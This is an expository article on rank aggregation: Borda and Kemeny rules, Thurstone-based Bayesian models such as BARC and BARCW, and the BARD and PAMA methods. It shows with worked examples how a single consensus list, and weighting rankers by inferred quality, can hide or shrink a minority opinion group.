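# Detecting groups of rankers with different opinions before combining their rankings

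## Rankings, consensus lists and two reasons why rankers disagree

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same things into one. The rankings might be voters' rankings of candidates, search engines' rankings of web pages, or football writers' rankings of quarterbacks. The mathematics began in the late eighteenth century at the French Academy of Sciences, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet backed rival ways of counting ranked votes. A *ranker* is a person or source that supplies a ranking, and an *entity* is one of the things ranked (voting theorists write "voter" and "alternative" or "candidate"). The *consensus list* is the single combined ranking.

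Any collection of rankings can be combined into a consensus list, even if the rankers disagree strongly. Sometimes most rankers hold roughly one ordering and a smaller set hold roughly another. An *opinion group* is a set of rankers whose rankings vary around the same underlying ordering. The consensus list alone doesn't show how many opinion groups the rankers form. Finding out means comparing the individual rankings before combining them, which requires a way to measure how far apart two rankings are and some account of why rankers differ.

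### What a ranking contains

In *Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (2016; final version in *Statistical Science*, 2022), Li, Yi and Liu define a ranking as a set of answers to the question "which of these two is higher?" that don't contradict each other. N entities form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so four entities form six pairs. A *full ranking* settles every pair, and a *partial ranking* leaves some open. One common partial ranking is the top-K list, which orders the first K entities and places the rest below them in no specified order. Li and colleagues treat a tie as a missing comparison, and they concede that this loses a little information, since "these two are equal" is not quite the same as no answer.

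Partial rankings are common in practice. In one of the paper's two data sets, 13 experts ranked 24 starting quarterbacks in week 12 of the 2014 American football season, but some experts left some players off their lists. In the other, 69 orthodontists judged 108 treated patients. The organisers split the patients into nine groups of twelve to make the job manageable, and each orthodontist ranked patients only within each group, so none of them compared patients from different groups.

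### Distance, and two ways to combine

The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of entities that they put in opposite order. For example, ABCD (A first, D last) puts B above C and D, while ACDB puts B below both. The two rankings agree on the other four pairs, so their distance is 2. Dividing by the total of six pairs gives a normalised distance of 2/6, or about 0.33. The normalised distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for a complete reversal.

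Borda's rule orders the entities by their average position. An equivalent method gives an entity one point for every entity below it on a ranker's list and adds up the points. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, works through a case with 21 voters and three candidates:

- 7 voters rank b, c, a
- 7 voters rank a, c, b
- 6 voters rank c, b, a
- 1 voter ranks a, b, c

Candidate a has the most first places (8) and c the fewest (6). But c is rarely last, and it gets 26 Borda points to b's 21 and a's 16, which reverses the order by first places. The average positions are 1.76 for c, 2.00 for b and 2.24 for a. Most fantasy-football websites combine their experts' rankings the same way, by taking the arithmetic mean of the ranks.

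The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses as the consensus list the ordering with the smallest total Kendall distance to all the rankers' lists. Young illustrates it with an example from Condorcet in which sixty voters compare three policies for reducing crime. More police beats longer sentences by 33 votes to 27, longer sentences beats job training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. These majorities form a cycle, so every ordering contradicts at least one of them. The Kemeny rule chooses "sentences, training, police", which goes against 18 + 25 + 33 = 76 pairwise votes. The next best ordering, "police, sentences, training", goes against 80. Borda's rule also puts sentences first, but it puts police second and training last.

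The two rules can therefore produce different consensus rankings from the same data. Averaging positions is trivial, while the Kemeny rule requires searching through all possible orderings. Four entities have only 24 orderings, but the number grows very fast, and no known algorithm is quick on every long list.

### Error or difference of opinion

Those sixty voters may have disagreed because they made mistakes or because they wanted different things. In the first case, one policy really does cut crime the most per dollar, another comes second, and voters sometimes misjudge the order. Without mistakes, they would all submit the same ranking. Condorcet thought of voting in this way, and Young calls it the "rationalist" view. In the second case, some voters care about punishment and others about second chances, and no amount of further evidence would bring their rankings together. Young calls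 this the "relativist" view and describes it as the dominant one in modern social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, make the same distinction between votes as noisy estimates of some absolute quality and votes as idiosyncratic preferences in need of a compromise. They think the noisy-estimate view suits tasks such as selecting documents especially well.

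How to treat a dissenting ranker depends on why rankers disagree. If they disagree only because of independent errors, and each is right more often than wrong, adding rankers helps. Condorcet proved that with two options, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. In this case, a ranker who disagrees with the rest is probably mistaken, and it makes sense to let the others outvote that ranker. If rankers hold different orderings, the dissenter has made no mistake for the others to correct, and adding rankers only gives a better estimate of how many people hold each ordering.

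The rest of the discussion uses a small invented example in which ten rankers order four entities. Six submit ABCD and four submit DBCA.

| Pair | Higher for the six | Higher for the four |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | C |
| A and D | A | D |
| B and C | B | B |
| B and D | B | D |
| C and D | C | D |

The two lists order five of the six pairs differently, a normalised distance of about 0.83, and agree only in placing B above C. In real data, even rankers who share an opinion differ in the details.

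Most people would see two camps in the table, but the usual methods make that conclusion surprisingly hard to reach. One reason is that the Kemeny rule gives the right answer whether voters are making errors about a correct ordering or disagreeing about values. Suppose first that a correct ordering exists, and that each voter in the crime example orders each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of everything else. Sixty voters and three pairs make 180 pairwise votes. If s of these agree with a proposed ordering, the probability of the observed votes, given that this ordering is correct, is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^(180−s), which is largest when s is largest. Since 180−s is the total Kendall distance from the proposed ordering to the voters' lists, the ordering most likely to be correct is the Kemeny ordering. Now suppose there is no correct ordering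 and we want a fair compromise among conflicting values. Young argues that the sensible compromise is the median ranking, the one with the least total distance to the voters' rankings, which is also the Kemeny ordering. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

An individual list also can't show whether a ranker made mistakes or holds a different opinion. Suppose ABCD is correct and each ranker gets each pair right with probability 0.6, and we exclude circular answers such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranker will then produce ABCD about 12 percent of the time and DBCA about 1.5 percent of the time. One DBCA among many rankings could easily be a mistake. But if ten rankers produce six ABCDs and four DBCAs, the pattern across rankers suggests a second opinion, because with that error rate about 87 percent of the lists should be neither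 ABCD nor DBCA.

Even the pattern of disagreement is evidence of different opinions only if the rankers' errors are independent. For two alternatives, Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the usual assumptions that there is a true ranking, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right, and that the votes are independent. Four rankers who all relied on the same faulty source would violate independence and look exactly like four rankers with a shared opinion. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, without independence, any voting rule gives the best estimate of the correct outcome under some model of the noise. Differences of opinion, on the other hand, can explain any set of lists, because ten rankers could always have ten opinions. An analyst therefore has to assume something about how much rankers with the same opinion vary, and then check whether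 one ordering plus that much variation is enough to explain the lists.

The orthodontists' rankings are a real example. In the 15 rankings that Li and colleagues print for one group of twelve patients, one expert places case A9 second and another places it last. Some of the experts may have been careless, or they may have looked at the same teeth and weighed different features. Li and colleagues write of "heterogeneous qualities or opinions" at this point and leave the choice between these explanations to the later analysis.

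### The Thurstone model

The assumption about variation usually takes the form of a probability model. The one that Li and colleagues build on goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Ranker j gives entity i a score that nobody else sees:

Z_ij = μ_i + ε_ij

Here μ_i is the underlying score of entity i, which is the same for all rankers, and ε_ij is random noise, drawn separately for each ranker and entity. Ranker j's list sorts the entities by their noisy scores, from highest to lowest. Because only the order is visible, the lists stay the same if we add a constant to all the μ's or multiply the μ's and the noise by the same positive factor. Li and colleagues therefore make the μ's sum to zero and fix the variance of the noise at 1.

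If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that a ranker puts entity A above entity B depends only on the gap between their underlying scores. The chance is about 56 percent for a gap of 0.2, 76 percent for a gap of 1 and 92 percent for a gap of 2. Thurstone's model seems more realistic than Condorcet's because its rankers mostly make mistakes when the scores are close, while Condorcet's voters are as likely to confuse the best entity with the worst as with the runner-up. Other noise distributions give other models, including the Plackett-Luce model.

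In the equation as written, rankers disagree only because of error, since each entity has a single μ_i no matter who is ranking. An analyst can make the equation more flexible in two ways. One is to let the amount of noise differ from ranker to ranker, so that some rankers are more careful than others but all have the same ordering in mind. The other is to let the μ's differ, so that different rankers have different orderings in mind. Li and colleagues do each of these in a separate model. Their basic model, BARC, has one opinion and equally reliable rankers, and it can also use measured features of the entities, such as a quarterback's passing statistics, to help estimate the μ's.

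### Estimating the scores

Li and colleagues estimate the μ's by Bayesian inference, which starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before seeing the data, and uses the data to turn it into a *posterior*, the distribution afterwards. In an example from Young, a hundred voters choose between two options. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time, and 55 of them choose a. If both options were equally likely to be better beforehand, the posterior probability that a is better is 0.983. The posterior also depends on the prior. If a had started with a probability of only 0.1, the same votes would raise it to about 0.87.

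There is no such simple calculation for a whole set of μ's, because the hidden scores could have taken any values consistent with the lists. The standard solution is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC. A computer draws a long series of random values, each depending on the one before, so that over time the frequencies of the values match the posterior. For BARC, the program fills in hidden scores that respect each ranker's order, then draws new μ's that fit those scores. It repeats this many times, with an extra rescaling step to speed up the process. Sorting the averages of the drawn μ's gives the consensus list.

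The draws also measure the uncertainty in each entity's rank. Sorting the μ's in each draw produces a ranking, so each entity has one simulated position per draw, and the range that holds the middle 95 percent of these positions is a 95 percent *credible interval* for its rank. An interval from 2 to 4 means that, given the model and the prior, the entity is very probably second, third or fourth in the common ordering. This interpretation depends on BARC's assumption that a common ordering exists. If the rankers actually hold two different orderings, the program will still produce an interval, and with enough rankers it can be narrow.

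## What a single consensus list leaves out

In the running example, six rankers submit ABCD and four submit DBCA. The Kemeny rule combines them into ABCD. This list matches the six exactly and differs from each of the four on five pairs, so its total distance is 4 × 5 = 20. No ordering has a smaller total, because ABCD matches the majority's order on every pair.

Borda's rule, which sorts items by average position, gives a different answer. A's average position is (6 × 1 + 4 × 4)/10 = 2.2, and D's is 2.8. B is second on every list and C is third, so their averages are 2.0 and 3.0. The resulting order is BADC, which none of the ten rankers submitted.

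| Combined list | Distance from each of the six | Distance from each of the four | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (Kemeny) | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| BADC (Borda) | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| DBCA | 5 | 0 | 30 |

Someone who saw only ABCD or BADC couldn't tell that the rankers had split six to four, even if they also knew the total distance. Suppose ten other rankers submit the lists ABCD, ADBC, BCAD, BCDA and DABC, two rankers to each. Six of them put A above B, as before, and the counts for every other pair are also unchanged. Both rules depend only on these counts, since an entity's Borda points are the pairwise votes it wins. So the results are again ABCD, at total distance 20, and BADC. But nobody in this second population submitted DBCA, and no list has more than two supporters.

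The two populations do differ in how much a second list would help. In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) choose the pair of lists that minimizes the total distance from each ranker to the nearer list. In the original example, adding the second list reduces the total from 20 to 0. With the five lists, it only falls to 8. Their polarization index divides this drop by the largest total that a single best list can have, which is half of all the pairwise votes (here 30). That gives 0.67 for the two camps and 0.40 for the five lists. A single list fits equally badly when half the rankers hold the exact reverse of the other half's ordering and when every possible ordering of eight candidates is equally common, but the index is 1 in the first case and 0.232 in the second. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025)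 extends the comparison to three or more lists, using the distance per voter.

These calculations require the individual lists, which aren't always available. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, try to recover groups from the pairwise counts alone, because privacy rules or the way a website logs clicks may make only those counts available. If their method could use at most two groups, it would find 60 percent for ABCD and 40 percent for DBCA in both populations above, which would be wrong for the second. The individual lists are therefore worth keeping when they exist.

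### Repeating the majority

If more than half of the rankers submit the same ordering, R, the Kemeny rule must return R. The rule chooses the list with the smallest total distance, which is the number of rankers who disagree with the list on each pair of items, added up over all pairs. Fewer than half of the rankers disagree with R on any pair. Any other list reverses at least one of R's pairs, and more than half of the rankers disagree with it on each reversed pair. The remaining pairs add the same amount as they do for R, so the other list has a larger total distance.

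Under the Kemeny rule, if 51 percent of rankers submit the same list, that list is the result, whatever the other 49 percent submit. The result can even be the exact reverse of a ranking with just under half the weight, as Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) point out in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*. If the 49 percent all submitted the same list and their share grew to 51 percent, their list would become the result instead.

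A group with less than half the weight can also dominate if the others disagree among themselves. Lederer and colleagues combined three rankings of 25 cities, giving 40 percent of the weight to income (GDP per capita) and 30 percent each to air quality and sunshine. The first seven cities in their Kemeny ranking are the seven richest, in order of income. Zurich comes third, although it is ninth for air quality and 23rd for sunshine. The air quality and sunshine rankings can outweigh the income ranking only on pairs of cities that both place in the opposite order. So a group with 49 percent of the weight might determine the whole consensus ranking or have no influence on it, depending on how much the other 51 percent agree.

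Real rankers seldom submit identical lists, but the consensus usually still follows the larger group. Suppose two groups make up 60 and 40 percent of a large population and disagree about which of two items should rank higher. If each ranker follows their own group's view 80 percent of the time, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 percent of the rankers will order the pair as the larger group does. Lederer and colleagues simulated sets of 40 rankings, with 75 percent from one cluster and 25 percent from another, and the Kemeny rankings fell inside the larger cluster.

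The exception is when the larger group is much less consistent. For example, the larger group might have 60 percent of the rankers, with members who follow its view only 60 percent of the time, while the smaller group's members follow theirs 90 percent of the time. Then only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 percent of the rankers side with the larger group, so the smaller group wins the pair. A reader who sees only the Kemeny list can't tell which group won.

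High average agreement doesn't rule out an excluded group either. In an example from Aledo and colleagues, half the population ranks four items 1, 2, 3, 4, another 40 percent swaps items 2 and 3, and the last 10 percent ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 agrees with the population on an average of five of the six pairs of items, but it agrees with the last 10 percent on none of them.

### Matching nobody

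Borda's BADC has the opposite problem. It puts B first and C last, although no ranker did either. This makes it a poor description of what the rankers think, because it combines two opinions into one that nobody expressed. It may still be a good group decision. If ten friends have to choose one restaurant, everybody's second choice may well be the best.

Something similar could happen with a real data set from 1968, in which 39 psychologists at a Dutch university ranked nine areas of psychology by how well each suited their own work. *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (Johnson, Henderson and Boys, 2018) reanalysed these rankings with a model that allows several groups. The posterior probability of a single group rounded to 0.00, and two groups were most probable. One group's ordering starts with experimental and mathematical psychology and ends with clinical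 and cultural psychology. The other's starts with social, educational and clinical psychology and ends with physiological psychology.

Johnson and colleagues call the two orderings almost opposite, which slightly overstates the difference, since the orderings differ on only 24 of the 36 pairs. An earlier analysis divided the psychologists into groups of 23 and 16, close to the 60/40 split in the running example. If all 23 had submitted the first ordering and all 16 the second, Borda's rule would put mathematical psychology first, although one group ranks it second and the other fourth. Johnson and colleagues warn that an aggregate ranking of these data "may be misleading".

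### Narrow intervals without agreement

A model such as BARC assumes that the rankers share one ordering, and its credible intervals measure only uncertainty about that ordering. A narrow interval therefore does not necessarily mean that the rankers agree.

The difference is easiest to see with only A and B. Assume that every ranker puts A above B with the same unknown probability, as in the Thurstone model with one shared set of scores, and that all values of this probability are equally likely beforehand. Now keep the split at 60/40 and add rankers:

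| Rankers | A above B | B above A | Posterior probability that A is first in the shared ordering | 95% credible interval for A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.73 | 1 to 2 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | over 0.999999 | 1 |

With a thousand rankers, the model leaves practically no doubt that A is first. Four hundred of them still put B first.

The same thing happens with more entities. Li and colleagues prove that if all the lists come from one set of scores, the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of rankers grows. If the rankers form two groups, the estimates will generally still converge, but to the single set of scores that best fits the mixture. The intervals shrink around these compromise scores, roughly halving in width each time the number of rankers quadruples.

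The width of the intervals depends on both how much the rankers disagree and how many rankers there are. When Li and colleagues applied BARC to the 13 experts' quarterback rankings, the intervals were wide for the mediocre players, on whom the experts disagreed most. If 1,300 experts had held the same mix of opinions, the intervals for the scores would have been about a tenth as wide.

### When one list is enough

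A single list can still be a good summary. If six rankers submit ABCD and four submit ABDC, both rules return ABCD, and the four disagree with it on only one pair out of six. Whether that disagreement matters depends on what the list is for. It doesn't matter to a funder who can pay for only the top two projects, but it does to one who can pay for three, because the order of C and D decides which project gets the last grant. The Kendall distance doesn't reflect this difference, since it counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom. A single list loses little only if the groups' rankings are close and agree on the comparisons that matter for the decision.

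Li and colleagues used BARCM, their model that allows for groups with different opinions, to estimate a separate ordering of the 108 patients for each of the three largest groups of orthodontists. Two of the groups have the same five patients at the bottom, and the third shares four of them. A single list would therefore identify the worst results fairly well. It would do less well at the top, where patient A1 comes first in one group and second in another but isn't among the largest group's top five.

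Li and colleagues also compared the overall list from BARCM with the one from BARCW, which assumes one opinion but lets the rankers' reliability vary. The normalised distance between the two lists was only 0.047, which they take as support for their view that differences in reliability explain most of the disagreement. But this seems weak evidence that the groups agree, because BARCM's overall list is itself an average over all the rankers. In the ten-ranker example, an analyst who knew about both groups and averaged the items' positions, weighting each group by its size, would get BADC again.

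The other argument for a single list is that the rankers may be looking for one common truth. Lederer and colleagues argue for a different, long-neglected rule of Kemeny's that gives smaller groups some influence. But they accept that the Kemeny rule's majority property is desirable "in epistemic and electoral settings", that is, when there is a correct ordering to find or an election to decide. If ABCD is correct, DBCA is wrong, and leaving it out loses nothing of value. This argument requires the rankers to have judged the same thing, with independent errors and better-than-even accuracy. Their lists should also look like the result of such errors, but six lists of ABCD and four of DBCA do not look like that.

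Elections are different because the losing voters aren't necessarily wrong. They have accepted a procedure that produces one result for everybody. Even then, officials normally publish each side's vote count as well as the winner. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking for sizable groups of rankers with different opinions, even when the analyst wants only one combined list.

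## How weighting rankers by inferred quality shrinks a minority's influence

Rankers who share an opinion can still differ in skill. A full-time football analyst probably ranks quarterbacks better than a casual fan, but a plain average gives both lists the same influence. Deng, Han and colleagues (2014) point out in *Bayesian Aggregation of Order-Based Rank Data* that most aggregation methods treat all rankers as equally reliable, although some are often much more informative than others. Someone combining rankings could weight the rankers by hand, but according to a Tsinghua University web page about the same work, *Bayesian Partition Models for Rank Aggregation*, there was no principled way to choose the weights.

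The alternative is to infer each ranker's weight from the lists. Without an answer key, the only evidence about a ranker is how well their list agrees with the others. A careless ranker agrees poorly with the rest, but so does a careful ranker in a small opinion group, and a model with only one underlying ordering can't distinguish the two.

### The BARCW model

BARCW, the second of Li, Yi and Liu's models, makes one change to the Thurstone model. The noise in ranker j's hidden scores Z_ij now has variance 1/w_j instead of 1, where w_j is the ranker's weight. The μ's are still the same for all rankers. Li and colleagues allow three weights, for reliable, mediocre and low-quality rankers:

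| Weight | Variance of the noise | Chance of correctly ordering two entities whose scores differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% |

Each of the three possible weights has a prior probability of one third, so a ranker's prior expected weight is 1.17. An earlier model, from 2014, let the square root of the weight take any value between 0 and 20. Li and colleagues prefer three values because the MCMC program then gets stuck less often, and they expect to lose little precision.

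A single comparison gives little information about a ranker's quality. Suppose A's underlying score is 1 higher than B's. After one comparison, a ranker who puts A first has an expected weight of 1.22, and one who puts B first has an expected weight of 1.01. If six rankers put A first and four put B first, the four have 36 percent of the total weight instead of 40. The effect is much larger when rankers order longer lists.

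For these, the program has to estimate the weights and the scores together. It first draws hidden scores that respect each ranker's order, as in BARC, and rescales them. It then draws a new weight for each ranker with probabilities

p(w_j | everything else) ∝ w_j^(N/2) × exp(−w_j S_j / 2)

Here N is the number of entities, and S_j = Σ_i (Z_ij − μ_i)² is the ranker's summed squared deviation from the common scores. The first factor increases with the weight, while the second decreases with it, more steeply when S_j is large. A ranker whose hidden scores are close to the μ's therefore tends to get a weight of 2, and one whose scores are far away tends to get 0.5.

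The μ's come next. Leaving out measured features of the entities, such as passing statistics, and writing σ² for the prior variance of the scores, the program draws each μ_i from a normal distribution with

mean = Σ_j w_j Z_ij / (1/σ² + Σ_j w_j)

variance = 1 / (1/σ² + Σ_j w_j)

The mean is a weighted average of the rankers' hidden scores, pulled slightly towards zero by the prior. A ranker with weight 2 counts four times as much as one with weight 0.5.

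### One update with ten rankers

This example again has six majority rankers and four minority rankers, but they rank 12 entities. We assume that at some point in the run, the majority's hidden scores have a mean squared deviation of 0.5 from the common scores, and the minority's have 2. As noise variances, these values correspond to weights of 2 and 0.5, so the minority looks just like a set of low-quality rankers.

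For a majority ranker, S_j is 12 × 0.5 = 6, and the formula gives:

- weight 0.5: 0.5^6 × e^(−1.5) = 0.0035
- weight 1: 1 × e^(−3) = 0.0498
- weight 2: 2^6 × e^(−6) = 0.1586

Dividing these by their total gives probabilities of about 2, 23 and 75 percent for weights 0.5, 1 and 2, so the expected weight is 1.74. For a minority ranker, S_j is 24 and the probabilities are about 86 percent, 14 percent and almost zero, so the expected weight is 0.57.

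The four minority rankers had 40 percent of the total weight when everyone counted equally. They now have 4 × 0.57 out of 4 × 0.57 + 6 × 1.74, or about 18 percent. The same mean squared deviations have different effects on lists of other lengths:

| Entities | Expected weight, majority | Expected weight, minority | Minority's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.71 | 25% |
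| 12 | 1.74 | 0.57 | 18% |
| 24 | 1.91 | 0.51 | 15% |
| Very many | 2 | 0.5 | 14% |

Longer lists strengthen the effect because every entity counts as separate evidence about the ranker. If a ranker's mean squared deviation is 2, each entity multiplies the odds that its weight is 0.5 rather than 2 by about 2.24. The odds are about 25 to 1 with four entities and about 16,000 to 1 with twelve. On a very long list, almost all rankers with a mean squared deviation above 1.39 get a weight of 0.5, and almost all those below 0.69 get a weight of 2.

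Counting each deviation separately is reasonable for careless rankers, because someone who makes a separate mistake on each of 12 entities has given 12 pieces of evidence of carelessness. But a single difference of opinion can move many entities at once. If one orthodontist cares mainly about the bite and the others care mainly about straight teeth, that one preference may change where the orthodontist ranks all 12 patients, and the formula will still count 12 deviations.

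Even with four entities, the weighting changes the result in the original example, where six rankers submit ABCD and four submit DBCA. With equal weights, sorting by average position gave BADC, which at least reflected both groups. If the minority has 25 percent of the weight, A's average position improves from 2.2 to about 1.74, ahead of B's 2.0, and D's falls from 2.8 to about 3.26, behind C's 3.0. The result is ABCD, the same as if the four had not taken part. BARCW sorts estimated scores rather than average positions, but its weights shift the result in the same direction.

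Weighting can also lower the reported uncertainty, even when the population is split 60/40. In the 12-entity example, the total weight rises from 10 under BARC to about 12.7 under BARCW. A higher total weight reduces the variance of each μ_i, so for given hidden scores, the uncertainty about the population's scores would be slightly lower under BARCW.

### How the gap widens

The next update starts from common scores that have moved towards the majority. The minority's deviations from these scores are now larger and the majority's are smaller, so the gap between their weights widens and the common scores move further towards the majority.

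A simplified calculation shows how far a minority's influence can shrink. Suppose six of the 12 entities get hidden scores averaging +1 from the majority and −1 from the minority, and the other six get the reverse. Within each group, individual scores have a mean squared deviation of 0.3 from the group's average. All ten rankers start with equal weight. The calculation behind the table keeps the hidden scores fixed, uses expected weights instead of random draws, and omits the prior on μ.

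| Round | μ for an entity that the majority favours | Mean squared deviation, majority | Mean squared deviation, minority | Minority's share of the weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.74 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 2.36 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 2.97 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 3.15 | 15% |

After that, the minority's share barely changes, because the weights are close to their limits of 2 and 0.5. These limits protect the minority's share somewhat. Under the 2014 prior, a ranker's expected weight is almost exactly (N+1)/S_j, with no limit near 0.5 or 2, and the same calculation leaves the minority with a share of about 5 percent.

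The real program also redraws the hidden scores in every round, so its numbers would fluctuate. Redrawing brings a minority ranker's scores as close to the current μ's as the ranker's order allows, which should slow the process. But a ranker with a low weight gets noisier hidden scores, which make another low weight more likely.

A smaller group can gain influence if its rankers are more consistent than the majority. Suppose the six majority rankers are much less consistent, with a scatter of 1.5 instead of 0.3, and the four minority rankers are slightly more consistent, with a scatter of 0.2. The same calculation then raises the minority's share of the weight from 40 percent to about two thirds. BARCW gives more weight to rankers closer to the common scores, and that closeness depends on a group's consistency as well as its size. Whichever group is farther from the common scores ends up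 with less influence than its numbers would give it.

### Three simulated opinions

Li and colleagues tested BARCW on 100 simulated data sets. In each, 100 rankers ranked all 20 entities. Each ranker belonged to one of three opinion groups, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

All the rankers had noise with variance 1, so they were equally reliable, and accurate weights would have been about equal. Instead, BARCW gave higher weights to the largest group and lower weights to the other two. Li and colleagues call this "intuitive and expected", since BARCW fits only one opinion, and they conclude that it "reinforces the majority's opinion".

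In another version of the simulation, all the rankers held the same opinion and were equally reliable, and BARCW gave them similar weights. So the unequal weights in the first simulation came from the differences of opinion.

With groups of 50, 30 and 20 rankers, the most extreme weights that BARCW allows would give the largest group 80 percent of the total weight and the others 12 and 8 percent. The largest group would then dominate the consensus list, even though it has only half of the rankers.

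However, the simulated opinions were very far apart. Li and colleagues drew the three groups' scores independently, except for the entity features that the groups shared. Under the settings they report, two groups' scores for the same entity typically differed by almost four times the standard deviation of the noise. Groups that agree on most entities would probably lose less weight, but the simulation doesn't show how much less.

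An analyst can check for groups of rankers with different opinions by using BARCM, which allows several opinions and identified the simulated groups almost perfectly. The check matters most if the analyst plans to publish only the BARCW list, because a low weight alone doesn't show whether a ranker was careless or in the minority.

### Quality in BARD and PAMA

Like BARCW, *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* estimates rankers' reliability and the consensus together. It uses pairwise comparisons, and alternates between improving its estimates of the item scores and of each user's accuracy. Two other methods, BARD and PAMA, define quality differently, so they penalise different kinds of disagreement.

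BARD, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2014, divides the entities into a relevant group, which good rankers should place near the top, and a background group. *Partition–Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the model in three steps. A ranker first puts the background entities in random order. The ranker then inserts each relevant entity into one of the slots before, between or after them, choosing slot t with probability proportional to t^(−γ). Finally, the ranker puts relevant entities that share a slot in random order.

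The exponent γ is the ranker's quality. With two background entities, a relevant entity can be ranked above both, between them or below both. These three positions are equally likely if γ is 0, and their probabilities are about 73, 18 and 8 percent if γ is 2.

In the ten-ranker example, the best-fitting division makes A and B the relevant entities and C and D the background. The six rankers who submit ABCD put both relevant entities in the first slot, so their best-fitting γ is as high as the model permits. The other four submit DBCA, which puts B in the second slot and A in the third, and their best-fitting γ is 0, the value for someone who ranks at random. BARCW is less severe, since its lowest weight is still a quarter of its highest.

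BARD is more lenient towards rankers who agree on which entities are relevant. A ranker who submits BACD gets the same γ as one who submits ABCD, because BARD ignores the order of A and B. For the same reason, it gives little information about which relevant entity is best.

Zhu and colleagues designed PAMA, the Partition–Mallows model, to recover that order. PAMA starts with the relevant entities and inserts the background entities among them, again with a power law, but counting slots from the bottom. The order of the relevant entities follows a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes exponentially less likely as its Kendall distance from the true ranking grows:

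probability ∝ exp(−φ γ_k d)

Here d is that distance, φ is the same for all rankers, and γ_k is ranker k's quality. γ_k also controls how well the ranker separates relevant entities from background ones. Zhu and colleagues tried a version with two quality numbers per ranker, but its performance was sometimes unstable.

If A belongs above B, a ranker who submits BACD has a lower quality in PAMA than one who submits ABCD. Under the model, a ranker with φγ_k equal to 1 puts A above B 73 percent of the time. A minority that agrees about which items are in the top group but not about their order would lose influence in PAMA but keep it in BARD.

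| | What counts against a ranker | Form of the quality estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BARCW | Hidden scores far from the common scores, for any entity | Weight of 0.5, 1 or 2 |
| BARD | Relevant entities placed below background ones | Exponent γ |
| PAMA | Misplaced background entities, and a different order among the relevant ones | Exponent γ_k, which also sets the Mallows spread |

All three assume one correct answer and independent rankers, but BARD has an additional procedure that, according to Tsinghua University, detects highly correlated rankers and adjusts for the information they duplicate. This is useful if four websites copied the same source. But four people who hold the same minority opinion may also look highly correlated, and treating their lists as duplicates would reduce their influence further.

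### When weighting helps

If rankers share one ordering but differ in reliability, weighting can make the combined ranking more accurate. Li and colleagues simulated ten rankers of 80 entities. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 for five rankers and 40 for the other five, so the variances differed by a factor of 64. BARCW gave the two groups clearly different weights, although its weights can differ by at most a factor of 4. Where measured features fully determined the true scores, the average normalised Kendall distance from the true ranking was 0.145 for BARC and 0.124 for BARCW. Where the features were nearly useless, weighting reduced this distance only from 0.274 to 0.259.

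The gains can be larger when some rankers contribute nothing. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, ten rankers ordered 100 entities, of which ten were relevant, and five of the rankers ordered everything at random. The error measure counts wrongly ordered pairs among the relevant entities and adds a large penalty for each relevant entity the method misses. The average error was 21 for PAMA, 23 for BARD and 116 for a plain Mallows model. With 300 entities, all three did worse, and BARD's average of 38 was far better than PAMA's 160. However, these simulations included no careful rankers with a second opinion, only random unhelpful ones, so the results don't show how the methods treat a minority.

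The 13 experts' quarterback rankings are a better test, because their accuracy could be checked at the end of the season. Li and colleagues used BARCW to estimate each expert's weight, and then compared the weights with the accuracy of the experts' predictions. Six experts had clearly higher weights than the rest, one was in the middle, and the other six had weights near 0.5.

Experts with higher weights predicted more accurately on average (correlation 0.784). With only 13 experts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. Li and colleagues also ran BARCM, which put all 13 experts into one opinion group. There was apparently no minority opinion to suppress, so weighting was appropriate here.

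The weighting hardly changed the consensus list, though. BARC and BARCW order only five of the 276 pairs of quarterbacks differently, all among players in positions 16 to 20. The largest change was for Joe Flacco, who is 19th in the BARC list and 16th in the BARCW list. Experts 1 and 5, who both had low weights, ranked him 24th, while the other eleven ranked him from 12th to 20th.

PAMA also placed the top seven experts, including the one in the middle, above the other six. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both methods used the same 13 lists and rate experts higher when they agree with each other. The end-of-season accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that agreement. Zhu and colleagues mention a 2007 method that trains the weights on outside data. With such data, a minority ranker who turned out to be right could get a high weight, which is much harder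 when agreement is the only evidence.

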